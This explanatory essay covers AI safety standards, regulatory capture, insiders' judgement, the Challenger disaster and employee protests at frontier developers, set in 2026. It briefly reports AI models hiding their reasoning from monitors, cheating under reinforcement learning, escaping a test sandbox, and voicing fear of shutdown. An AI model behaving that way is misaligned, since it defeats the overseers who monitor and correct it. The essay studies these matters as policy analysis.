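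Mikita Balesni says he was trying to broker a safety standard among several companies before OpenAI dismissed him in October 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly said that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra. Koch and two co-authors pointed out that OpenAI's own technical paper describes the model as harder to monitor.

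Pachocki may have meant what he said, since a developer that holds back alone may just lose customers to its competitors. That risk is why an agreement was needed, but Astra came out without one. The case also shows that such efforts can depend heavily on a few employees, because Balesni lost his access to OpenAI's directors when he lost his job.

The EU Code suggests that evaluators may need to see a model's written reasoning, provided this is compatible with security. But this access is of little help if the written reasoning no longer reflects how the model reached its decision.

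### A limit on how capable models become

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a more ambitious agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the agreement's shared measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea of limits and argued for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

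Perplexity comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. It is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely answers. A better model that gives the correct token a probability of one in two every time has a perplexity of 2.

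Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) understood the proposal to mean that each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. To use invented figures, developers might stay above a perplexity of 3 until their monitors caught 99 per cent of a model's attempts to evade its safeguards, and then lower the limit to 2.8.

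This measure is attractive because a company can calculate it before deciding how to turn the model into a product. Kaplan agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be, and published Anthropic's figures in return for OpenAI's. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity after pretraining, and one could then become far better at hacking through months of reinforcement learning. A developer that had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to use its computing power for that later stage. Employees at both companies told Mills that reinforcement learning already encourages capable models to cheat, so the limit could worsen a problem it was meant to contain.

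Companies would also need to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same way for their figures to be comparable. They would have to keep that text out of the training data, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has already seen. An outsider would probably have to hold the text and run the test.

Agreeing on the milestone is likely to be harder than agreeing on the number, because a perplexity score can be calculated but deciding whether a company can "understand and monitor" its model takes judgement. If each developer makes that judgement alone, the limit will stop applying as soon as a confident executive says the milestone has been reached. Kaplan and Pachocki have made useful progress by publishing figures that companies usually keep secret, but neither of their companies had bound itself to a limit.

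### Expertise and regulatory capture

The best reason to let insiders write standards is that they know things nobody else does. Only people with access to the strongest models could have discovered early that some of these models hide their reasoning. Rules also go out of date quickly, and a company can revise its framework in a week, while a legislature may need years. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", according to Duball.

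Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to favour the interests of the industry they are meant to govern. It can happen without bribery, since an official who depends on companies to explain their technology may gradually adopt their view of it, and a legislator short of time may copy a company's document because nobody else has written one. Companies can also decide which question everyone discusses. The Accord, for example, is about whether a developer's controls work, and leaves the developer to decide whether to train a more dangerous model.

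In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, and the government kept the framework confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asked him to publish it. Security may justify withholding some details, but secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect, because outsiders who can't read the rules can't tell whether officials set them or accepted what the companies offered.

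Bommasani and colleagues proposed a compromise for California called "trust but verify". Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, they advised the state to use the industry's expertise but have others check companies' safety claims. This approach works well against false claims but less well against weak rules, because an evaluator can verify that a company ran every test in its framework even if the framework left out the most important one.

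Capture is hard to prove, because lawmakers whose law resembles company policy may simply have copied a good idea. The clearest evidence comes from choices where safety and the company's interests conflict, such as who selects the auditor, who may rewrite the rule and how large the penalty is. The Accord lets companies select the auditor and rewrite the rules, and it sets no penalty. SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks and caps fines at a level they can easily afford. The EU Code has stronger backing on each point, although companies commented on its drafts too.

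Large firms often welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. SB 53 avoids this form of regulatory capture because its heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million. Mandatory audits could still put smaller firms at a disadvantage if legislators extended them to all developers, and Desai warned against pricing out smaller companies.

### When a standard changes what its authors do

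Companies can easily accept a standard that describes what they already do, so their reactions roughly indicate how much a standard requires of them. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, complaining that it went beyond the AI Act, but signed the Accord on the day Trump presented it. This suggests that the Code required more than the Accord, although a chief executive sitting beside the president has other reasons to sign.

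How specific a standard is matters more than who drafts it. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, wrote the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed by early December. The agreement grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Outsiders wrote these principles, but it would be hard to tell whether a company had broken a pledge as general as taking "a human-centred approach". OpenAI's own staff wrote the rule on Critical models, and it did affect Astra, because it specified a particular ability and what had to follow.

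That rule also proved hard to keep as soon as it applied. OpenAI halted only part of its work on Astra and was still rewriting its framework at the time. Anthropic's promise to pause was stricter, and the company abandoned it without ever using it. Both companies had made their commitments when the models they covered were still hypothetical and keeping the commitments required no sacrifice.

A legal duty can make it harder for a company to weaken its safety standards, but SB 53 doesn't forbid it. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It could relax a rule and release a model four days later, and the public might not learn about the change until three weeks after the launch.

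## How far can insiders' judgement be trusted?

Even a precise safety rule works only if people interpret the test results correctly. Insiders at frontier developers and in older industries have missed real dangers and raised false alarms. Their warnings are usually worth checking, but neither a warning nor a reassurance from an insider is enough to establish whether a model is dangerous.

### The Challenger launch decision

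On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

Some insiders had distrusted the joint for years. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring's history of the Marshall center, describes how two Marshall engineers called for a redesign in January 1978, three years before the first shuttle flew. In 1981 hot gas got past an inner O-ring during the second flight. The shuttle returned safely from that flight and from later ones with similar damage, and managers came to expect the damage. In July 1985 NASA restricted further launches because of the O-ring problem. Marshall's booster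 manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Five days before Challenger's last launch, a Marshall report listed the problem as closed because Thiokol had filed a plan to fix it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the "normalization of deviance", in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Nobody has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen, because each step is small and experience seems to justify it.

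### How the burden of proof moved

On the evening before the launch, with temperatures of about 18°F (−8°C) forecast overnight, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA and recommended a delay until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Roger Boisjoly, their chief expert on the seals, argued that cold would harden the O-rings and slow them down, so they might not close the joint in the fraction of a second after ignition. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the 53°F launch, he had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got through.

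NASA's managers replied that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). They asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's team left the call for about half an hour to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing for a delay, but a senior executive told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and Thiokol approved the launch.

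Contractors normally had to show NASA that a launch was safe, but that night Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Lund, who had dropped his opposition to the launch, told the Rogers Commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". When the evidence is too thin to prove either claim, the outcome can depend on which side has to prove its case, and under the normal rule the shuttle would have stayed on the ground.

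The engineers also presented their case badly. Dunar and Waring point out that none of Thiokol's charts plotted O-ring damage against temperature. Three of the 20 earlier flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four flights below 63°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Boisjoly was right about the cold, and his company had the figures to support him, but nobody had compiled them.

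### Misconduct or mistake?

People who have studied the accident still disagree about the managers. The Commission blamed a flawed process in which the officials with the final say never heard about the engineers' objections. It thought these officials would almost certainly have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. In a 2009 book he stressed the commercial pressure on his employer. According to *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), a blog post that compares his account with Vaughan's, Thiokol could have lost more than a billion dollars because NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing a large contract. Thiokol also faced a contractual penalty of $10 million if the boosters delayed a launch, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after challenger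 lingering guilt and lessons learned*.

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct too, but she told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the actions she first thought were violations had followed NASA's rules. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, for example, the Commission mistook waivers, which were a formal procedure, for reckless exceptions. Vaughan concluded that the managers sincerely believed the joints were an acceptable risk. Dunar and Waring largely agree, and accuse the Commission of dismissing what Marshall's staff told it.

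Commercial pressure can influence even sincere judgements. Thiokol could earn up to 14 per cent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 per cent for its safety record. Managers who work under such terms for years may honestly come to believe that a risk is small.

Which account is closer to the truth matters for AI. If executives knowingly take a risk, a whistleblower can expose them. If staff have grown used to a warning sign, they will truthfully tell an auditor that they see no problem, and the auditor will have to compare current practice with the original rule. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that models were escaping their sandbox and let the test run. That could have been an early stage of normalisation, but a few weeks is a short time for a habit to form, so it could also have been just a bad decision.

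Knowing about the problem doesn't prevent it from happening again. After Challenger, NASA changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. The investigators' report echoed the findings on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

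In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. His job was to test whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. During long conversations, it produced text about being a person and being afraid of being switched off.

Lemoine took his claim to executives that spring. Google's ethicists and engineers reviewed it and told him that the evidence did not support it. He also looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of a congressional committee, and published a transcript of the conversations. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

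Most AI researchers rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including fiction about conscious machines, so it can produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any. Lemoine had also asked leading questions, one of which assumed that LaMDA wanted his colleagues to know it was sentient. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said the model was telling her what she wanted to hear, but that would explain its answers to him equally well.

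No agreed test for sentience exists, so nobody could disprove Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. But his position at Google gave him little advantage over his critics, because his main evidence was a transcript that anyone could read. Months of talking to LaMDA may even have made him a worse judge of it.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that academics could not check its claims without the full model.

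OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had already built and published a similar model, using about $50,000 of computing power. Their version did not lead to a wave of fake news either, which suggests that OpenAI's caution was not the reason for the lack of harm.

The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, but OpenAI had presented the delay as an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The nine-month wait did the public little harm. Later models made convincing fake text cheap to produce, so the researchers had identified a real danger several years too early. In the longer term, the episode damaged their credibility, because critics could bring up GPT-2 whenever a developer held back another model.

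### Why most alarms can be false

When grave dangers are rare, even good judges will raise mostly false alarms. Staff at a frontier developer might have 1,000 safety concerns in a year, of which 20 are grave and 980 harmless. If they flag 80 per cent of the grave concerns and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, executives will receive 16 real alarms and 49 false ones. Only about a quarter of the alarms will be real, and the other four grave concerns will never reach the executives.

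These figures are invented, but with numbers like these an executive could reasonably feel that staff are always worrying about nothing. Ignoring the staff would still be a mistake, because a concern they flag has a 25 per cent chance of being grave, compared with 2 per cent for a concern picked at random. A 25 per cent chance can justify a day's investigation, even though the alarm is probably false.

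Suppose a second team, as accurate as the first, reviews every concern independently. The company can choose to act only when both teams flag a concern, or to act when at least one does.

| When the company acts | Alarms | Grave concerns caught | Share of alarms that are real | Grave concerns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team flags it | 65 | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| Both teams flag it | about 15 | about 13 | 84% | about 7 |
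| Either team flags it | about 115 | about 19 | 17% | about 1 |

Requiring both teams to agree makes the alarms far more believable, but the company misses more grave dangers than it did with one team. Acting on either team's flag has the opposite effect. Compared with requiring agreement, it catches about six more grave dangers and adds about 93 false alarms, so it is the better rule if missing a grave danger is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A sensible company might check the logs when either team is worried, but cancel a training run only when both are.

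A second team is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both read the same misleading summary, they will probably both miss the same danger. On the call before the Challenger launch, Thiokol and NASA were looking at the same incomplete charts.

### The unilateralist's curse

An employee can publish a company secret without anyone else's agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) models this kind of situation. Any member of a group can take some action alone, and each honestly estimates whether it would do more good than harm. The estimates vary, and the action happens if just one person thinks it worthwhile. So the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody will act when they shouldn't.

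A company with a dangerous secret has to worry about its least careful employee, because one person is enough to reveal it. If 500 people know how to get around a model's safeguards, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish the method, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the employees decide independently, which is unrealistic for colleagues who read the same documents and talk to each other. If all 500 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would be 1 per cent. If they belonged to ten teams and the members of each team always agreed, it would be about 10 per cent. The figure for a real company is unknown, but it probably lies between 1 and 99 per cent.

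Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position lean towards the group's judgement, for example by discussing the decision, voting, or leaving it to someone they all accept. An employee who is about to publish should ask why hundreds of colleagues who know the same facts have not. She could also go to a regulator first, since a mistaken report there does less damage than one posted online.

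But colleagues may be silent because they are afraid, or because each expects someone else to speak. Suppose the 500 employees know about a danger the public needs to hear about, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 61 per cent. A shared fear of dismissal would make silence even more likely.

Anyone who wants to follow a group's judgement has to ask its members what they think, because their silence doesn't reveal it. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, was one of 34 people who took part in the teleconference about it. He was in the room when his executives rejoined the call and approved the launch, but he didn't tell NASA that the engineers still objected. He told The Public's Radio that this was what he felt most guilty about. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour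 of launching, and that nobody polled him before the final decision.

### What staff and the public expect

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff and 10,980 American adults for a study it published, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but differed about what it would be able to do by 2030.

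| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The groups seem to share a view of how AI affects jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the disagreement mainly to different beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

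The public could answer "don't know" in their survey, while staff could only skip questions in theirs. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, according to 박 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study. The researchers left those answers out. If they had counted them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the public's 39 per cent would have fallen to between 31 and 34. When the polling firm asked another sample of the public in September, the figure rose from 39 to 44 per cent.

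None of this shows which group is right. Anthropic's staff use the strongest models every day and may know about unpublished results. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many of its staff write software, which AI does unusually well. Their pay may also affect their judgement. Even if they are right about scientific discovery, AI may take much longer to do most of a nurse's or a plumber's work.

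The survey's forecasts also concern AI's abilities, and someone can be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about how dangerous it will be. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed attitudes to AI with the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Pew, which surveys public opinion, had found the American public far more apprehensive than AI experts, who were mostly optimistic. Yet some of the most alarming predictions come from people who work at frontier developers, so insiders do not share a single view.

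### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies talk about catastrophe because it helps them sell. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies the model is powerful, and frightened legislators may pass rules that favour large firms. OpenAI faced this accusation over GPT-2, and it became more pointed in autumn 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to list its shares.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that slowing down could buy time for alignment research and "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). On 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to ask him how he could invite Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. In the letter, quoted in Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: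 Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026), he wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue.

Moreno's complaint doesn't fit the marketing theory very well. He thought the warnings caused panic and conflicted with a share sale, whereas according to the theory they help sell the shares. Both effects are possible, since a powerful technology may attract some investors while others may worry that governments will restrict it.

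Whether a warning could be marketing depends partly on its subject. A company that says its model can break into almost any computer could also be advertising it, but saying that it can't reliably monitor the model gives customers a reason to stay away. Private warnings are even harder to explain as marketing. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring were not addressing customers. Coxon did address the public, but he made a personal sacrifice to do so.

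The charge that insiders' warnings are marketing is most plausible when executives publicly describe how powerful their models are, and least plausible when staff privately report a failure. A warning may be true even if it makes the company money. An independent evaluator who can repeat the test can check the result without knowing why the company announced it.

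## Do safety-minded employees change their company, or does it change them?

Some researchers who fear advanced AI take jobs at frontier developers, hoping to make them safer. Others think this is a serious mistake, partly because the job will change how the recruits think. Safety-minded employees have produced useful research and rules, but there is much less evidence that they can stop a profitable project. The clearest tests are two staff protests at Google, one of which worked for a while.

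### The case for joining

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last major update August 2024), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, information security and company safety policy. It advises readers to avoid most others, from training larger models to marketing, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

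The main attraction of joining a frontier developer is access. A safety researcher there can experiment on models that outsiders can't use, with far more computing power, and can talk to the people who would apply the results. An outside researcher has to publish a method and hope that someone at the company reads it and persuades a manager to try it.

Many good ideas still start outside the companies. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model can do even if it is trying to evade its overseers, and frontier developers later adopted it. But someone at each company had to understand the idea well enough to use it. Safety frameworks, which Anthropic's staff helped develop before California law required them, are probably the best example of what insiders can achieve, though METR deserves some of the credit.

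Supporters of joining also point out that the company will fill the job anyway. If a careful researcher turns it down, the next candidate may be just as skilled but less worried about the risks.

Some applicants use the same reasoning to excuse harmful work, on the grounds that someone else would do it if they didn't. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing because a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and the high salaries suggest that skilled people are scarce. Also, if the next candidate is almost identical, a recruit does little harm by joining, but also little good.

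### The case against joining

Critics argue that most jobs at a frontier developer help it build more capable models sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them. Safety work can have this effect too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and engineers train the model to give more answers like those rated highly. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell.

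80,000 Hours replies that a lot of alignment research probably reduces risk overall, though it admits experts disagree about which research does. It adds that slowing down now might lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, because the world would keep building computer chips in the meantime.

Much of this dispute is about whether a frontier developer can solve alignment at all. Someone who gives the companies a 20 per cent chance might happily spend a career raising it to 20.01 per cent, while someone who thinks they are bound to fail will see that work only as speeding up AI development.

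Another objection is that safety staff make a company look respectable. Executives can mention the safety team to legislators and customers whether or not they follow its advice. Critics also worry that people who work for AI companies, or hope to, will stop criticising them in public. But people do listen to those who have worked at a frontier developer, as the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation showed, though Coxon got that attention by leaving.

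The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered many of these objections when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, and because he believed a person could do good work even at a company that was harmful overall.

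Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic to try to avoid giving it more credibility than he thought it deserved. He also agreed beforehand that he would need the company's approval to write about his work there, but could write freely about AI in general as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. A less established recruit would probably find such terms harder to get.

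Critics argue that a recruit will absorb her colleagues' views, because several thousand people have far more opportunities to influence her than she has to influence them. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, and says that changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join. Carlsmith plans to stay in touch with people who hold other views, but he wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since some of those opinions might be right.

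### How the pressure builds

Suppose a safety researcher joins a frontier developer and receives $3 million in shares that vest over four years. If delaying a model for six months would cut the company's value by 10 per cent, recommending the delay could cost her $300,000.

A stock market listing could ease or worsen this conflict of interest. Before the listing, she may be able to sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, which leaves much of her wealth dependent on one business. Once the company is listed, she can sell her vested shares, usually after a waiting period, and invest the money elsewhere. But she still can't sell her unvested shares, and in the months before a listing everyone at the company has a strong reason to avoid bad news.

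Giving the shares to charity doesn't fully solve the problem. An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith wrote that the company matches donations by relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity. If such an employee has promised shares to a charity, each extra dollar of share value could bring the charity four dollars. The employee would no longer gain personally, but would still want the price to rise.

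Carlsmith decided to accept his equity for now, while acknowledging the conflict of interest. One reader had objected that people who judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune if they decide it isn't. A company could meet this objection by paying its safety staff the same total in cash.

Deadlines add to the pressure. Engineers can spend three weeks repairing a fault without much argument if the researcher finds it three months before a launch. If she finds it eight days before, she has to ask for a delay, and a quick partial repair starts to look reasonable.

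Her manager may then make the familiar argument that a competitor is about to release a similar model anyway. If she accepts it each time, she will never ask for a delay.

A safety-minded employee's manager probably decides what she works on, how much computing power she gets and whether she deserves a promotion. 80,000 Hours advises employees to be selective about what they oppose and to do their jobs well, because colleagues take criticism more seriously from a strong performer. The advice is sensible, but she may have to help with several launches before she has enough goodwill to oppose one. She may also keep saving that goodwill for a more important dispute.

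### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Nobody has randomly given shares to some safety researchers and cash to others to see how their judgements differ. But Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments on a similar problem. Pairs of students read the same documents from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had claimed $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy.

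When students learned their roles before reading the documents, those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver did. When other students learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $7,000. In the first group, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent in the second. Both groups read the same documents and had a reason to be accurate, so knowing which side they were on probably affected how students read the evidence.

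These students had only a few dollars at stake, and they were playing opposing parties in a lawsuit, which may have encouraged them to take sides. Safety researchers have training and professional standards that could protect them. But they have much more money at stake, and they know which conclusion will suit their employer before they see the test results.

Warning students about the bias didn't help. In another experiment, asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 to 4 per cent. This result gives some support to OpenAI's plan to have a colleague write a dissenting report on each safety case. The experiments also give a reason to doubt the Anthropic employee who told Carlsmith's readers that equity hardly affected his or her decisions, since people can be biased without noticing.

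### When the critics leave

A company's staff can become less critical even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 of the 100 people on a safety team are critical of the company. Each year 30 per cent of the critics and 10 per cent of the others leave, and a quarter of their replacements are critics. After three years the team has about 23 critics. An outsider might think the company had changed the critics' minds, when many of them had left.

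People who leave can still influence AI development elsewhere. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, partly because of differences over safety. Their departure created another large group of safety researchers, but also another competitor for OpenAI.

It is hard to tell how much a developer's staff have changed for this reason, because people leave for many reasons at once. Google DeepMind lost several senior researchers in August 2026. According to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), current and former employees blamed low morale there on delayed models, departures and an internal fight over defence contracts.

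Many employees who worry about AI risk have also stayed at frontier developers. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed July's open letter. So the job doesn't necessarily make people complacent about the risks. It may affect what they do more than how worried they are, since the signatories asked the government for ways to slow AI down while still working for the companies building it.

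### What one recruit might add

A simple calculation shows why informed people disagree about joining an AI company. If a recruit would do the equivalent of 10 months of good safety research a year, and the person the company would otherwise hire would do 8, she adds 2 months' worth a year.

Suppose she is also slightly more likely than that person to change a major decision, such as whether to launch an unsafe model. If her chance is higher by 1 in 200 each year and changing the decision is worth 400 points, this adds another 2 points a year on average. But she is also more skilled, so she speeds up development more, which subtracts 3 points. Joining is then worth 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 point a year.

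| Assumption | Extra safety work | Chance of changing a decision | Faster development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| The other candidate is just as good at safety work | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| The other candidate does only 4 points of safety work | 6 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| The job makes her stop objecting to unsafe decisions | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| She speeds up development more than expected | 2 | 2 | −5 | −1 |

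These values are invented, and small changes to them turn a good decision into a bad one. The chance of changing a major decision is especially hard to estimate. If it is 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 200, the benefit of joining disappears, and no applicant could tell those two chances apart. Her other options also matter. If she could add 2 points a year at an independent evaluator, she should go there even if the original figures are right.

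### Project Maven

Employees who act together have a better chance of changing a major decision, as OpenAI's staff showed when they helped to bring back Sam Altman in 2023. In 2018, Google employees opposed their company's involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They worried more about how people would use AI in war than about losing control of it, but their protest is still a useful test of staff influence.

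Google let the contract expire in March 2019. In 2018 it had also published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Later that year it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. But the Pentagon continued Maven, and the technology company Palantir took over Google's work.

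In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. The 2018 protesters had won a real concession, but they had no way to stop management from withdrawing it once the pressure was gone.

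### The Pentagon deal of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. About 800 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from accepting a deal without such limits. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he thought Google could easily replace 100 ordinary engineers but would listen to a few stars. He therefore organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed it. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that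 Dean ever threatened to leave Google over its own deal.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a body to review military work. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never evaluated it. Meanwhile, senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not sign an unrestricted deal. This is only Turner's side, and he acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason he didn't know about.

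On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories, who included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, argued that Google couldn't monitor how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet. Google signed the deal within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, so the negotiations were probably almost finished when the letter arrived.

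*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that the contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Turner says the contract's language on ethical limits isn't binding.

Several things had changed since 2018. The new letter had far fewer signatures, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled. Maven was worth a few million dollars, while classified AI work could eventually bring in billions. Google also had more competition. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements to provide AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If Google had refused, it would have lost the business without keeping AI out of those networks, and Anthropic's experience suggested the government might also punish Google.

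The protests still had some effect. According to a March news report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because its staff had forced it out of Maven. They worried it might withdraw again. Turner also notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

According to Turner, Hassabis distrusts formal oversight boards and thinks it is better to take part in decisions from inside. Turner replies that Hassabis did take part and still didn't secure a single binding limit. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders have no way to check.

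Turner left Google, and so did Dean in August, although no public evidence links Dean's departure to the deal. In October the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind staff who had resigned over military work or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Their departures leave fewer people to organise future protests.
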